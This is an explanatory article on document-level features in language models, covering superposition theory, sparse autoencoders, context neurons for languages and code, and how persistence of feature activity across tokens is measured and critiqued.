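# Document-level features in language models: activity that persists across many tokens

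## Document-level features and the sparsity that superposition theory assumes

A document-level feature is a property of a whole text, such as its language, topic, genre or programming language, that a language model represents at one token after another. Such features are rare across a large collection of text, because most documents are not in French, for example, but they can stay active for hundreds of tokens in a row in the documents where they apply. This pattern matters to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, because the standard theory of how models store features and the standard tool for extracting them both treat each token separately.

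A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer adds its output to. Transformers also have attention, a mechanism that copies information from earlier positions to later ones. The vector at a comma can therefore encode that the surrounding text is French, even though a comma looks the same in English.

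### Features, superposition and interference

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, and most researchers take it to be a direction in the space of activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found no definition of the word that fully satisfied them. They worked with the idea of a property to which a large enough network would reliably give a neuron of its own. On the directional view, an activation vector $h$ is a weighted sum,

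$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength on this input, zero if the feature is absent.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. It has room for far more directions that are nearly perpendicular, and superposition is the use of such overlapping directions to represent more features than there are dimensions. The cost is interference. If all directions have length one, measuring $h$ along $w_i$ gives

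$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j,$$

and everything after $f_i$ is error from other features that happen to be active on the same input.

This error is tolerable when features are rarely active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026), a survey, works through the smallest case, two on/off features stored in a single dimension. One feature pushes the number up by 1 and the other pushes it down by 1. A ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, reads both features back correctly unless they are on together, in which case they cancel and both look absent. If each is on with probability $p$, independently of the other, that happens with probability $p^2$, or about one input in 12,000 at $p = 0.9\%$. A purely linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The argument for superposition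 therefore depends on a nonlinear readout and on two features rarely being active on the same input.

### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows the feature directions of a trained language model in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network used to look for them. It learns to reconstruct each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the vector into a list of coefficients, most of them zero, and its decoder multiplies each coefficient by a learned direction and adds up the results. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between this sum and the original vector. Each dictionary entry, with its coefficient at each token, is a latent. A latent is a candidate feature, but it may not match any feature the model uses.

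An SAE's sparsity budget is the number of latents it may use per token. To limit this number, the earliest SAEs for language models pass the encoder's output through a ReLU and penalize the sum of the coefficients (the L1 penalty), so training pushes small ones to zero. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients at every token. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses dictionaries of 16,384 latents with a BatchTopK budget of 20, or about 0.12% of the dictionary per token on average. One of the two models it studies, Pythia-160M, has a residual stream of 768 dimensions.

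In all of these designs, the encoder processes one activation vector at a time. Luo and colleagues give this limitation as the starting point of their work. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) similarly object that SAE training treats tokens as independent draws from one distribution.

### How the toy model generates its data

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in very small networks trained on synthetic data, where they could fix the features themselves, rather than in a language model. Each input is a vector $x$ with one entry per feature. The network compresses it to a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and rebuilds it as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$, where the matrix $W$ and bias $b$ are learned. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $x'$, weighted by each feature's importance.

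Each entry $x_i$ of an input vector is zero with probability $S$ and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the basic case, every feature has the same $S$ and is zero independently of the others. Each example is also drawn independently. The loss is an average over single vectors, which Elhage and colleagues split into terms by the number of nonzero entries. As $S$ approaches 1, nearly all inputs have one active feature or none. No term depends on the previous example, so shuffling the data would not change the loss.

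Elhage and colleagues justify the sampling rule partly with examples from language. They note that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King and most are not part of a clause describing music. Both remarks are true and support a high $S$. But a clause about music lasts for several tokens, and the rule scatters those tokens across the whole dataset.

The set-up remains in use. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, switch each feature on independently at random, with 10,000 features and an average of 50 active at once in their main experiments. They find a critical width above which the network represents every feature. This width grows roughly in proportion to the average number of active features, which is again a count within one input. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, draws 100 features independently for each sample, with the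 small difference that active values lie between $S$ and 1. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) also feeds sparse random inputs to a simplified version of the autoencoder, with an odd power function in place of the ReLU and no bias. One generalisation lets the pattern of zeros follow any distribution, which allows features to occur together, but each input is still a single vector rather than part of a sequence.

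Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 toy model by Sharma and colleagues that adds time but still assumes inputs are independent across features and time steps. In this model, a recurrent network must hold each input and output it some steps later. Shi and colleagues point out that correlated sequences would add further terms to the loss.

### A French feature

Suppose a corpus consists of equally long documents, 1% of them in French, and a model has a feature for French text that is active on 90% of the tokens in those documents and on no others. The feature's corpus frequency, the share of all tokens on which it is active, is 90% of 1%, or 0.9%. Its within-document density, the share of tokens on which it is active in the documents where it applies, is 90%. A toy model would include only the corpus frequency, as $S = 1 - 0.009 = 0.991$.

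| | Document-level pattern | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus frequency | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Expected activations in a 500-token French text | 450 | 4.5 |
| Expected activations in a 500-token text in another language | 0 | 4.5 |
| Share of 500-token texts with at least one activation | 1% | about 99% |
| Chance that the feature is active at the next token, given that it is active now | 90% | 0.9% |

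The last row assumes that the 10% of French tokens on which the feature is inactive are randomly distributed, and it ignores the ends of documents. The two columns have the same value for the one number the sampling rule uses, but they differ by a factor of 100 in the middle of a French text.

The last row is also a simple measure of persistence, the tendency of a feature's activity at one token to continue at later ones. Luo and colleagues define a graded version for SAE latents. They take the tokens where a latent is active and measure how far the activation vector still points along the latent's direction a given number of tokens later. They subtract the average over all tokens, then divide by the same difference at the moment of activation. A value of 1 means the signal has fully persisted, and 0 means it has returned to its usual level. The same ratio for the on/off pattern of the French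 feature is about 0.9 at any distance within the document.

A feature's density does not determine how long it stays active without a break. In a 500-token document, a feature active on every second token has the same density as one active on only the first 250 tokens, but it is never active on two tokens in a row. Even at 90% density, the French feature's active runs would average only 10 tokens if its gaps fell at random. Unbroken activity over hundreds of tokens requires a density very close to 100%, or gaps that cluster together.

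A latent for French text can be silent on some tokens of a passage that is French throughout. This is called intermittent firing: the latent switches on and off while the relevant property of the text stays the same. The pattern may reflect the model's representation or only the dictionary that the SAE has learned.

### Why text has this pattern

Writers keep to one language and subject for pages, while the grammatical role of their words changes from one word to the next. In *Integrating Topics and Syntax*, Griffiths, Steyvers and colleagues (2004) built this difference into a statistical model of text, long before anyone looked for features in transformers. They combined two existing models: a topic model, which treats a document as a mixture of topics and ignores word order, and a hidden Markov model, which moves through a chain of unseen word classes, each depending on the last few.

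The combined model first draws one mix of topics for the whole document. For each word, it then draws a topic from that mix and a word class that depends on the preceding word's class. One class is reserved for content words. If the model draws that class, it picks the word from the chosen topic. Otherwise it picks the word from the class itself, which might contain prepositions or pronouns. All words therefore follow short-range syntax, but only content words depend on the document's subject.

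Griffiths and colleagues fitted the model to about 13 million words of educational and general text. Without labels, it separated prepositions, pronouns and past-tense verbs from topics such as farming or the heart and lungs. It also fit the data better than either component alone. The division depends on the corpus. In a further experiment on machine-learning papers, the model grouped "model", "algorithm" and "network" with the syntactic words because nearly every paper used them. By the same reasoning, a feature for French would carry no information in a corpus that was entirely French.

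The mix of topics persists in this model, but each word's topic is drawn anew, and function words don't depend on the mix. A detector that looked only at the current word would therefore switch on and off throughout a medical article. A language model's activations can track the topic more steadily because they also depend on earlier text. Bhalla and colleagues rely on this when they divide the causes of a token into high-level variables, which stay nearly the same across a sequence, and low-level variables, which are tied to the particular token. In their example sentence about photosynthesis, they expect a feature for plant biology to be active throughout and a feature for plural nouns to be active only at words like "plants".

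The notation of superposition theory does not distinguish document-level features from token-level ones. Shi and colleagues give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples of features, and treat each as an entry that is nonzero with some small probability. This is a fair description of both features at a single token.

### Three assumptions that real text may break

The basic toy model assumes that features at a single token are independent. Real features often violate this assumption, since a text in French is unlikely to be a Python program. Whether two features are independent in this sense depends on their co-activation, meaning how often both are active at the same token, and not on their persistence. Suppose that 1% of documents are legal contracts, independently of language, and that a contract feature behaves like the French one. Both features are highly persistent, yet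 they are active together on 0.0081% of tokens in the corpus, exactly as independence predicts. Those tokens all lie in French contracts, where the features are active together on about 81% of tokens. Elhage and colleagues trained some toy models on correlated features, but each example was still drawn independently of the others.

The French feature violates the assumption that tokens are independent. In SAEs, this assumption comes from the training objective, as *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows with a Bayesian reading of that objective. On this reading, the reconstruction error measures how well the latents explain the activations, and the sparsity penalty represents a prior belief about which latents are likely to be active. The penalty is a sum over tokens, and a sum of log-probabilities corresponds to a product of probabilities, so the implied prior treats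 the latents at each token as independent of those at every other token. For example, 450 activations of equal strength receive the same total penalty in one French letter as they would across 450 unrelated documents. The prior favors neither case, so the encoder can still return the same latent at each token if the activation vectors stay similar.

Lubana and colleagues derive from the same result the assumption that the number of active features follows one fixed distribution at every position in a text. The number itself can still vary. In the toy model of Guo and colleagues, it typically varies by about 7 either side of a fixed average of 50. BatchTopK also fixes an average, while TopK allows no variation. Real text could break this assumption even if its tokens were otherwise independent, for instance if the average count rose with position. One reason to expect a rise is that a model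 has almost no context at the first word of a document, but by the four-hundredth it may be representing the language, the genre, the subject and who is speaking. With a fixed limit of 20 active latents per token, each of those lasting properties that has its own latent takes up one place at nearly every token, leaving fewer for the details of the current word.

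## Language, topic, genre and code features found inside models

Researchers found units that stay active over long passages well before anyone applied sparse autoencoders to language models. The early cases come from recurrent networks, which read a text one step at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained small networks of this kind to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code. Some memory cells tracked recognisable features of the text. One was active inside quotation marks, others inside comments or strings, and one became more active as the code became more deeply indented. The quotation cell held its value through a quotation of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100 characters.

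The networks were LSTMs, a design in which each memory cell $c$ follows the rule

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is new content, $i_t$ controls how much of it enters, and the forget gate $f_t$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old value is kept. Karpathy and colleagues found several cells whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, and described them as nearly perfect integrators. But a gate held at 0.9 keeps less than a billionth of a value after 230 steps, while one held at 0.999 keeps about 79%. To hold a value through a long quotation, a cell needs a gate very close to 1, or new input along the way.

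In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, one byte at a time. One unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative, a property closer to document level. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, against 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. When the researchers held the unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote reviews in the matching tone, though some of the negative ones contained positive sentences.

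The accuracy figure uses the unit's value at the end of each review, so it doesn't show how long the unit had been in that state. Radford and colleagues also plotted the unit's value through six strongly worded reviews and described it as a running estimate of local sentiment, which is a weaker claim than saying that it labels the whole document.

### Context neurons in transformers

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately through a large set of neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched these blocks in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that indicate what kind of text the model is processing.

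Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that may use at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, a probe uses only the single most informative neuron. They averaged each neuron's activation over a sequence and trained probes to predict one of three labels: the language of a European Parliament document, the programming language of a GitHub file, or the part of the Pile (a public training corpus) that the text came from.

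A neuron that was active only on French nouns would also have a high average activation on French text, so Gurnee and colleagues recorded the chosen neurons at every token. They found neurons that were active almost only on French text, Go code, or US Patent Office documents. The Go neuron, in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter model, was active on the keyword "return" only in Go. Many programming languages use that keyword, so the token alone could not have distinguished Go from the others.

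To test whether the model uses these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues ablated them by fixing their activations at zero for every token. They then measured the loss, which is higher when the model gives lower probability to the actual next token. Ablation raised the loss on matching text and barely changed it on other text. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, removing one neuron raised the loss on French sequences by 8% on average, compared with 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons.

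The larger model may have several neurons that encode whether a text is French. A search for the single best neuron would miss the others, so the larger model does not necessarily use this information less.

The neurons also matched their labels imperfectly. Many of the code neurons were inactive inside code comments, and the French neuron was active on French names in non-French text. Gurnee and colleagues stress that it is extremely hard to prove that a neuron represents only one property, partly because the neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

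Gurnee and colleagues looked for these neurons because of an argument about superposition. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so a model can store a huge number of phrases in overlapping directions with little risk that two are active together. Properties of a whole text, however, can coincide, and they affect predictions at many tokens. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that a model might therefore use a whole neuron for one such property to avoid interference. The neurons they found fit this idea, but finding a clean neuron for French does not show that it exists for this reason.

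### Recomputing a feature or copying it forward

A transformer can keep a feature for French text active in two ways. It can recompute the feature at every position, where attention gathers evidence from the surrounding words and the feed-forward block uses that evidence to detect French again. It can also copy the feature, in which case attention carries it to later positions from an earlier one that has already computed it.

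The difference would matter when a text changes. If a French page switches to English, a recomputed French feature fades as the French words move out of attention's range. A copied feature could stay active after that, until something in the model overrides it.

The most detailed evidence for recomputation comes from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, analysed its first layer directly from the weights. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which gives every earlier token a weight and adds up information from those tokens accordingly. Gibson split each weight into a part that depends on position and a part that depends on the token:

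$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{\text{pos}_i \cdot \text{content}_i}{\sum_j \text{pos}_j \cdot \text{content}_j}.$$

Six heads in this layer spread their attention broadly and depend only weakly on which tokens they see. For these heads, the denominator is an average over many tokens, so it changes little within a text and not much between most texts. Gibson estimated it once, from a single "calibration text", and then treated it as a constant. The heads' combined input to neuron $j$ becomes a simple sum,

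$$\sum_i \text{pos}_i\, c_j(x_i),$$

where $c_j(x_i)$ is a fixed contribution from the token $x_i$. To find what a neuron responds to, one can list the tokens with the largest contributions.

Neuron 704, for example, is active in Commonwealth English and not in American English. Words such as "favour", "BBC" and "NHS" contribute positively to its activation, while "favor", "GOP" and "baseball" contribute negatively. These words differ in subject matter as well as spelling, so a British article about baseball would contribute both positively and negatively. Gibson found more than 100 context-sensitive neurons, including ones for astronomy, religious texts and code.

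To check the approximation, Gibson replaced the token at each position with "the" and ran the model. This keeps the current word constant, so any change in a neuron's input must come from context. Across 1,000 web texts, the simple sum had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true contribution of the six heads and left about 14% of the variance in that contribution unexplained. It worked less well on texts such as the Bible, which have an unusual share of common function words.

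This mechanism produces persistence without any memory. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, also combines six of the model's first-layer heads and describes the result as a bag of the previous 50 tokens, meaning a summary that ignores their order. If all 50 tokens had equal weight, moving forward one token would replace one fiftieth of the evidence. A ten-token English quotation in a French page would replace a fifth of it, and the sum could still clearly indicate French.

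Gibson's argument for a stable denominator treats the surrounding tokens as independent draws from a distribution specific to the text. Griffiths and colleagues made a similar assumption about the topics of words. In both cases, persistence comes from the distribution, which stays the same while the words change. Gibson's result covers one layer of one small model. Gibson notes that the method is harder to apply to models with rotary position encoding, in which a head's relative attention to two tokens can vary with their positions. Pythia models use this encoding.

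### The German neuron from input to output

The best-studied context neuron is a neuron for German in Pythia 70M. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, identified it as neuron 669 in layer 3, counting layers from zero. They took 10,000 activation values from German text and 10,000 from English text, all from European Parliament documents, and fitted a threshold to separate the two languages. The neuron had an F1 score of 0.97 on held-out values. F1 combines precision (the share of values above the threshold that are German) with recall (the share of German values that are above the threshold).

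This score also says something about within-document density. Let $r$ be the share of German values above the threshold and $q$ the share of English ones. With equal numbers of each,

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + q}.$$

A score of 0.97 requires $r$ to be about 0.94 if $q$ is zero, and higher if there are any false alarms on English. If each value comes from one token, the neuron is therefore above its threshold on at least 94% of German tokens in this material. Like any density, this figure does not show how long the neuron stays active without a break.

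Quirke and colleagues did not trace how evidence of German reaches the neuron, but Pythia's architecture limits the possible routes. The attention heads and the feed-forward block in each layer receive the same input, so a neuron in layer 3 can use only what attention delivered in layers 0, 1 and 2. The neuron's own output is available to attention only from layer 4 onwards, so, unlike an LSTM cell, the neuron cannot receive its own activity from the previous token. The earlier layers have to supply the evidence again at each new token.

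Those layers could still do some copying. For instance, layer 1 could detect German at one position, and heads in layer 2 could copy the result to later positions. Or the layers could gather common German words at every token, as in Gibson's account of GPT-2. The experiments suggest that word counts may be enough. Quirke and colleagues tested short phrases by placing them after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent in German. Such a prompt has no grammar or topic, so if the neuron is active there, individual words must be enough to activate it.

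The German neuron's effect on the model's output is much clearer. When Quirke and colleagues fixed the neuron at its average value on English text, the model's loss on German rose by more than 10%. The neuron produces part of this effect directly, by raising the probability of frequent German tokens while leaving frequent English ones nearly unchanged. The rest passes through later layers, where some neurons detect the start of a common German sequence and predict its continuation, but only while the German neuron is active.

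Ablating the German neuron more than doubled the loss on 189 such three-token sequences. Quirke and colleagues note that they chose sequences that depended strongly on the neuron, so the figure doesn't apply to German phrases in general. But the result shows that a feature of the whole text can control features of a few tokens.

The model learned to predict the sequences early in training, at about the same time as the neuron began to distinguish German from English. At that stage, ablating the neuron barely affected the predictions. The model's dependence on it grew slowly over the rest of training, while the predictions hardly improved.

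Quirke and colleagues suspect that the connection reduces interference. Phrase detectors probably share neurons with many other features, so unrelated text could activate them. Requiring the text to be German would block most of these errors. They offer this as speculation and did not measure interference.

### Dictionary latents for scripts, subjects and code

Some document-level features line up with single neurons, as context neurons show, but many do not. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained sparse autoencoders on the model's 512 neurons and studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail.

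Its latents included one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. Both properties can be detected from the token itself. An Arabic letter identifies its script, so a latent for Arabic script can stay active through much of an Arabic page without the model recomputing the script from neighbouring tokens or copying it from earlier ones. Only symbols shared between scripts, such as the full stop, would need context. A script latent is therefore weaker evidence of a document-level feature than a latent that separates French from English, which share an alphabet.

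*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active per token on average. For 82% of the latents sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in the preceding layers correlated with the latent above 0.3. A search through neurons would probably have missed most of these latents.

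Several latents correspond to subjects. One is active in discussions of neuroscience books and courses, and in text on psychology and related philosophy. Another, for immunology, lies close to latents for particular diseases, immune responses and vaccines. Templeton and colleagues looked at the texts that activated latents most strongly. They then asked a second model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well about 1,000 activations of each of four latents, including the neuroscience one, fitted the proposed descriptions. The strongest activations all fitted well, and weaker ones fitted less well.

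Such ratings measure specificity, which is how often the subject is present when the latent is active. Within-document density is how often the latent is active when the subject is present. A neuroscience latent that is active on 1 token in 100 of every neuroscience article and nowhere else has perfect specificity but a density of 1%. Templeton and colleagues call this second quantity sensitivity and say they had more difficulty measuring it. They found that a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was strongly active on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, but this check covers only one sentence per language.

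They also tested what latents do by clamping them, or holding them at a chosen value while the model runs. Clamping a latent for transport infrastructure to five times its usual maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. When a latent for errors in code was clamped to a high value, the model produced an error message for correct code. At a strongly negative value, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

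The code-error latent may also be a case of copying. In a short Python function, it was active almost continuously from a misspelt variable name onward. However, an attention head at each later position could attend to the misspelling and detect the error again, so the pattern alone does not show whether the activity was copied.

A more suggestive latent marks functions that perform addition, and it is active even on the name of a function that only calls another function that adds. To classify the calling function, the model has to carry over something about the function it calls. Templeton and colleagues did not trace how attention does this, and the latent marks particular names rather than a whole file.

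### Removing and adding language latents

Language is the property for which researchers have tested dictionary latents most directly. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced a test for such latents based on directional ablation. If $\hat d$ is a latent's direction, scaled to length one, the test replaces each activation vector $x$ with

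$$x' = x - \hat d\,(\hat d \cdot x).$$

The new vector has no component along the latent's direction. The model then continues from this vector, and the change in loss on each language measures how much the direction mattered for that language.

*LangFIR* (2026) applied this test to Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. For each language and layer, the experiment removed the top two language-specific directions. The loss rose substantially on text in that language and hardly changed on text in other languages. The effects were generally larger in later layers. Removing the English directions, however, had almost no effect in most layers. *LangFIR* suggests as one explanation that the model's information about English is mixed up with general concepts.

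This result contrasts with the 0.2% effect of a single French neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The experiments used different models and methods, so the figures are not directly comparable. But many neurons can add to the same direction in the residual stream, and removing that direction would remove all their contributions at once.

Adding the directions of language latents to a model's activations can shift its output towards a chosen language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) selects latents that are often active in one language, multiplies their directions by a chosen factor and adds them to the output of a feed-forward block. The paper also uses these latents to identify the language of a text, by counting how often they are active in it.

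None of these tests requires a latent to be active at every token. Directional ablation removes the direction at every token, including those where the latent is zero. Steering applies a constant signal that the model might never produce on its own. Counting also works when a latent is active on only a minority of tokens. A latent active on 20% of French tokens and 0.1% of English ones would separate most pages easily. The tests show that models use language-specific directions, but they don't measure how steadily a latent stays active.

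### Strength of the evidence for each kind of feature

| Kind | Main case | Effect of an intervention | Activity within documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | German neuron (Quirke and colleagues) | Loss on German up by over 10% | Measured; the F1 score implies at least 94% of sampled tokens |
| Code | Go neuron (Gurnee and colleagues) | Higher loss on Go code | Recorded at every token; many code neurons are inactive in comments |
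| Genre | Patent neuron (Gurnee and colleagues) | Higher loss on patents | Recorded at every token |
| Topic | Neuroscience latent (Templeton and colleagues) | Clamping changed output for a related latent, on transport | Inferred from activating examples |

The evidence for language features is strong. They appear as neurons and latents in several models, and removing or adding them has the expected effects. The evidence for code features is the next strongest, and includes neurons for particular programming languages and latents for more abstract properties such as errors. Many code neurons are inactive in comments, but whether this counts as intermittent firing depends on how the feature is defined, since a comment is part of a Go file but is usually written in English. If the neuron is correctly tracking the local text, as it may be, its inactivity in comments would not count as intermittent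 firing.

The evidence for genre features is thin, even though Gurnee and colleagues measured activity token by token. The probe's label was the document's source, and patents differ from other text in vocabulary, layout and legal phrasing as well as in genre. Comparing patents with technical articles about the same inventions would help separate these factors. Gibson's neuron for religious texts has the same problem, because scripture is both a subject and a style of writing.

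Topic latents are numerous and often easy to recognise, but the evidence about their density is the weakest of the four, partly because topics are harder to label. Parliamentary records are already labelled by language and GitHub files by programming language, so researchers can count a latent's activity on all the relevant tokens. For a topic such as neuroscience, someone first has to decide which passages count. If they choose those passages by looking at where the latent is active, the measured density will be too high.

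In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) study a separate group of latents that are active on a large share of all tokens in a corpus, rather than only in certain documents. They link these latents to functions such as tracking position, marking parts of speech and "context binding", and argue that the latents reflect real structure in the model.

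## How long activity along a feature lasts in real text

A neuron that is active on 94% of German tokens might stay on for pages at a time, or it might switch off every few words. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the neuron's activity on each token with its activity on later tokens, and having a baseline for how much agreement to expect.

### A two-state chain

The simplest yardstick is a two-state chain, in which a feature is either on or off and its next state depends only on its current one. Let $a$ be the probability that an active feature stays on at the next token, $b$ the probability that an inactive one turns on, and $p$ the corpus frequency. Over a long text the feature turns on as often as it turns off, so

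$$(1-p)\,b = p\,(1-a).$$

Active runs last $1/(1-a)$ tokens on average. The correlation between the feature's state at one token and its state $\tau$ tokens later is

$$\rho(\tau) = (a-b)^{\tau} = \left(\frac{a-p}{1-p}\right)^{\tau}.$$

Suppose that $a = 0.99$ and $p = 1\%$. Active runs then average 100 tokens, and the gaps between them average 9,900. The correlation at a lag (distance) of 50 tokens is $0.9899^{50}$, or about 0.60. If activity were instead drawn independently at each token, an active feature would be no more likely than an inactive one to be active at the next token, so $a = p$. The correlation would then be 0 at every lag and the average run would be barely longer than one token, although the corpus frequency would still be 1%.

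The chain's correlation decays exponentially with lag, halving about every 68 tokens, and is below 0.01 at a lag of 512. Real features need not follow this curve. The French feature described earlier, for example, stays at about 0.9 throughout a document.

### Correlations between whole activations

Lubana and colleagues measured whole activation vectors, which requires no assumption about what the features are. They ran text from the Pile through Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B and, at evenly spaced tokens, computed the cosine similarity between the current activation and earlier ones. Their appendix lists lags of 5 to 20 tokens, and the plots in the conference version extend to about 30, so this measurement does not cover lags of hundreds of tokens. The similarities differed noticeably between early and late positions in a text.

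For comparison, Lubana and colleagues built a stationary surrogate, which is artificial data with the same statistics at every position. They averaged the similarities at each lag over all positions and used that average at every position. The surrogate therefore has the same average similarity at each lag as the real activations, so a difference between the two shows that similarity changes with position. This comparison can't show whether nearby activations are correlated, because the surrogate keeps that correlation.

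Persistence and stationarity are separate properties. The two-state chain is stationary because its statistics are the same at every token, but its successive states are far from independent. The prior that Lubana and colleagues attribute to SAEs assumes both independence and a fixed distribution, and the surrogate tests only the assumption of a fixed distribution.

Another weakness of the cosines is that they reflect whatever all texts have in common, because the described procedure does not subtract the average activation. If this shared component shrank or grew with position, the cosines would change even between tokens of unrelated documents.

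The most striking figure in the paper comes from a different calculation, which does subtract an average. For each token, Lubana and colleagues took the activations of the preceding tokens and found the weighted sum of them that came closest to the current activation. With 500 preceding tokens, this sum captured up to 80% of the variance. The conference version also prints a fitted curve for each model:

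$$1.31 - 1.58\,x^{-0.17} \quad\text{and}\quad 1.35 - 1.52\,x^{-0.14}.$$

If $x$ is the number of preceding tokens, the curves give about 22% to 23% at 9 tokens, 44% to 47% at 40 tokens and 71% to 76% at 500.

Part of this growth is automatic, because adding vectors to the sum can never reduce the share it captures. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random directions would capture about 22% of a vector that had no preferred direction. Lubana and colleagues plot a baseline with random directions to account for this. But real activations do have preferred directions, so 500 activations from unrelated documents would probably capture more than 500 random vectors would. Without a comparison to unrelated documents, it is unclear how much of the 80% depends on the particular text.

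The weights in the sum also depend on the activation the sum is meant to match. The 80% is therefore the share that earlier activations can express, which may be more than anyone could predict from them before seeing the current token.

### Whether a higher dimension means more information

Lubana and colleagues also estimated how many directions the activations occupy at each position. They scaled every activation to length one and compared activations at the same position in different documents. Their measure of intrinsic dimension at position $t$ is an estimate of

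$$d_t = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\left[(x_t \cdot x'_t)^2\right]},$$

where $x_t$ and $x'_t$ come from two randomly chosen documents. If the activations are spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, $d_t$ equals $k$. In both models it rose steadily with position.

The surrogate for this test shuffles the positions within each document separately. Every position then holds a random mixture of early and late activations, so the estimate is nearly constant. The difference between the real and shuffled results shows that late activations have a different distribution from early ones. It is not evidence for or against persistence, because the calculation uses only one token from each document. The dimension would rise in the same way if neighbouring tokens were independent.

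Lubana and colleagues conclude that activations become "denser" as a text goes on, with more information and more concepts to explain. The increase in information is plausible, but their measure, the dimension of the activations, does not establish the full conclusion. For example, a model might distinguish 10 subjects at an early position and 200 at a later one, always representing the subject with a single active feature. If the subjects are equally common and their directions are perpendicular, the dimension rises from 10 to 200. The activations then carry more information about the document, but each still contains one active feature, so an SAE would not need a larger sparsity budget.

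The dimension can also rise when no new direction comes into use. Suppose that a share $m$ of the activations' squared length lies along one direction common to all texts, and that the rest is spread evenly over $k$ others. Then

$$d = \frac{1}{m^2 + (1-m)^2/k}.$$

With $k = 500$, reducing $m$ from 10% to 5% raises the dimension from about 86 to about 232. This can happen because the measure, like the cosines, includes the average activation. Random noise spread over many directions would also raise the dimension, without adding information about the text.

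The rise is good evidence that the distribution changes with position. A more direct test of whether the number of active features grows would be to hold the reconstruction error constant and count how many latents an SAE needs at each position.

### Persistence along single latents

Very different sets of features can produce the same correlation between whole activations. A correlation of 0.60 at a lag of 50 tokens could mean that every feature follows the chain described above, or just as well that 60% of the variance comes from features that never change within a document while all the others start afresh at each token. Luo and colleagues make this general point to explain why they measured latents one at a time.

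They trained SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Some were BatchTopK SAEs and others were Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones learn more general latents. Neither design includes any rule about time. If $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, scaled to length one, then $p_j^{(t)} = d_j \cdot x^{(t)}$ measures how far the activation at token $t$ points along it. In this notation, the persistence ratio described earlier is

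$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[p_j^{(t)}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[p_j^{(t)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[p_j^{(t)}\right]}.$$

Here $f_j^{(t)}$ is the latent's activation, and $\mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t)}]$ is the average projection over all tokens. For a two-state feature whose projection is 1 when on and 0 when off, $R_j(\tau)$ equals the correlation $\rho(\tau)$.

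The latent's activation determines only the starting tokens. After that, the ratio depends on the projection onto $d_j$, which can stay high at tokens where the latent is inactive. Other features also affect the projection if their directions overlap with $d_j$. A high ratio therefore shows that the model's activations keep pointing partly in the same direction, but it doesn't show whether the latent stays active.

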